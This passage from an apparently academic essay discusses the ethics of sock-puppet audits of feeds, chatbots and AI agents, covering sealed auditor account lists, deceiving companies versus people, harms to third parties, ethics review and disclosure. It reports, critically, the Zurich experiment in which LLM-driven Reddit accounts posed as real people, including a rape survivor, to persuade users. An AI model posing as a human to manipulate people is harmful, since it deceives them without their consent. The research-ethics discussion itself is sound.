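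Privacy is a good reason to restrict scraping, since scraped posts belong to people who didn't agree to take part, but a weak reason to restrict an audit that records only what a chatbot tells the auditor's own accounts. Server load is a weaker reason still, since even a large audit adds very little to a popular product's traffic.

If a safe harbour requires researchers to register their accounts in advance, the company knows which ones are puppets and could treat them better than ordinary customers. Volkswagen cheated emissions tests in a similar way, by programming its diesel engines to recognise them. One solution would be for a university or regulator to keep the list of accounts sealed. If the company's fraud system flagged an account, the company could ask whether it was on the list, and would learn about that account only. The auditor would have to exclude that account from then on,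 but could keep the rest.

### Deceiving a company and deceiving people

Every sock-puppet audit involves deception, since it only works if the system treats the account as a real customer's. The housing audits described at the beginning also involved deception. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court even allowed a Black tester who had never intended to rent a flat to sue over false information about vacancies. The usual defence is that a company with many customers has a weaker claim to honesty from an auditor than a private person does, that the public has an interest in the result, and that the company would behave differently if it knew it was being audited. This defence is weaker when the auditor could learn the same thing honestly, for example by running the agent through an API.

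The justification for sock-puppet audits does not extend to deceiving people. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used LLM-driven accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts used false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had not agreed to take part and believed they were talking to people. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. When the experiment came to light, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

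That experiment studied persuasion, and an audit of a feed or chatbot seldom needs to post anything. But even accounts that don't post can affect other people. GPT-4o's accounts on X gave out roughly 14,000 likes. That number is negligible for X as a whole, but a writer with few followers might mistake several of those likes for real encouragement. During training, Haroon and colleagues' puppets played each channel's videos about 7,900 times on average. Channels at the political extremes may have gained views and advertising money this way if YouTube didn't filter the puppets out. A study that needs engagement can limit such effects by using as few accounts as its sample size calculation allows, and by using watch time instead of likes where either would trigger personalisation.

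The risks that auditing an agent poses to others depend on what the agent can do. A simulated diner who lets the agent book a table takes it from someone else, so the auditor should stop before the booking. A simulated patient who describes suicidal thoughts may trigger a safety review and take up a human reviewer's time. Conversations and thumbs-down ratings can end up in a company's training data, so the auditor should opt out of training if the product allows it. Before doing so, the auditor should check that opting out doesn't also change the memory under study.

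University ethics boards may not catch the harm an audit can do to other people. In the United States, federal rules require review when researchers interact with living people or obtain identifiable private information about them. A board may decide that a company's algorithm is not a human subject and that no review is needed. It then won't consider the interests of people who receive the puppets' likes or who want the restaurant table a puppet has booked. An auditor can still ask the board for advice, and should if the simulated users will write anything a person might read.

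Studies with real users raise the more familiar questions of consent and privacy, including the privacy of people outside the study. If participants donate their chatbot's memories so that an auditor can calibrate puppets, those memories may describe a partner's illness or a colleague's divorce, and the participant cannot consent on that person's behalf. The auditor could let participants delete entries before sharing them and avoid publishing the raw text.

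The last decision is when to tell the company. Telling it before the audit would let it change its behaviour, so most auditors will wait until they have their data. After that there is little reason for secrecy. Disclosure lets the company point out errors before publication, and a list of the accounts lets it remove their likes and exclude their conversations from training. If the auditor has found something dangerous, such as a chatbot that reassures patients with chest pain, they should tell the company at once. They can first deposit a dated copy of the transcripts with a third party, in case the company fixes the fault and then denies that it existed.
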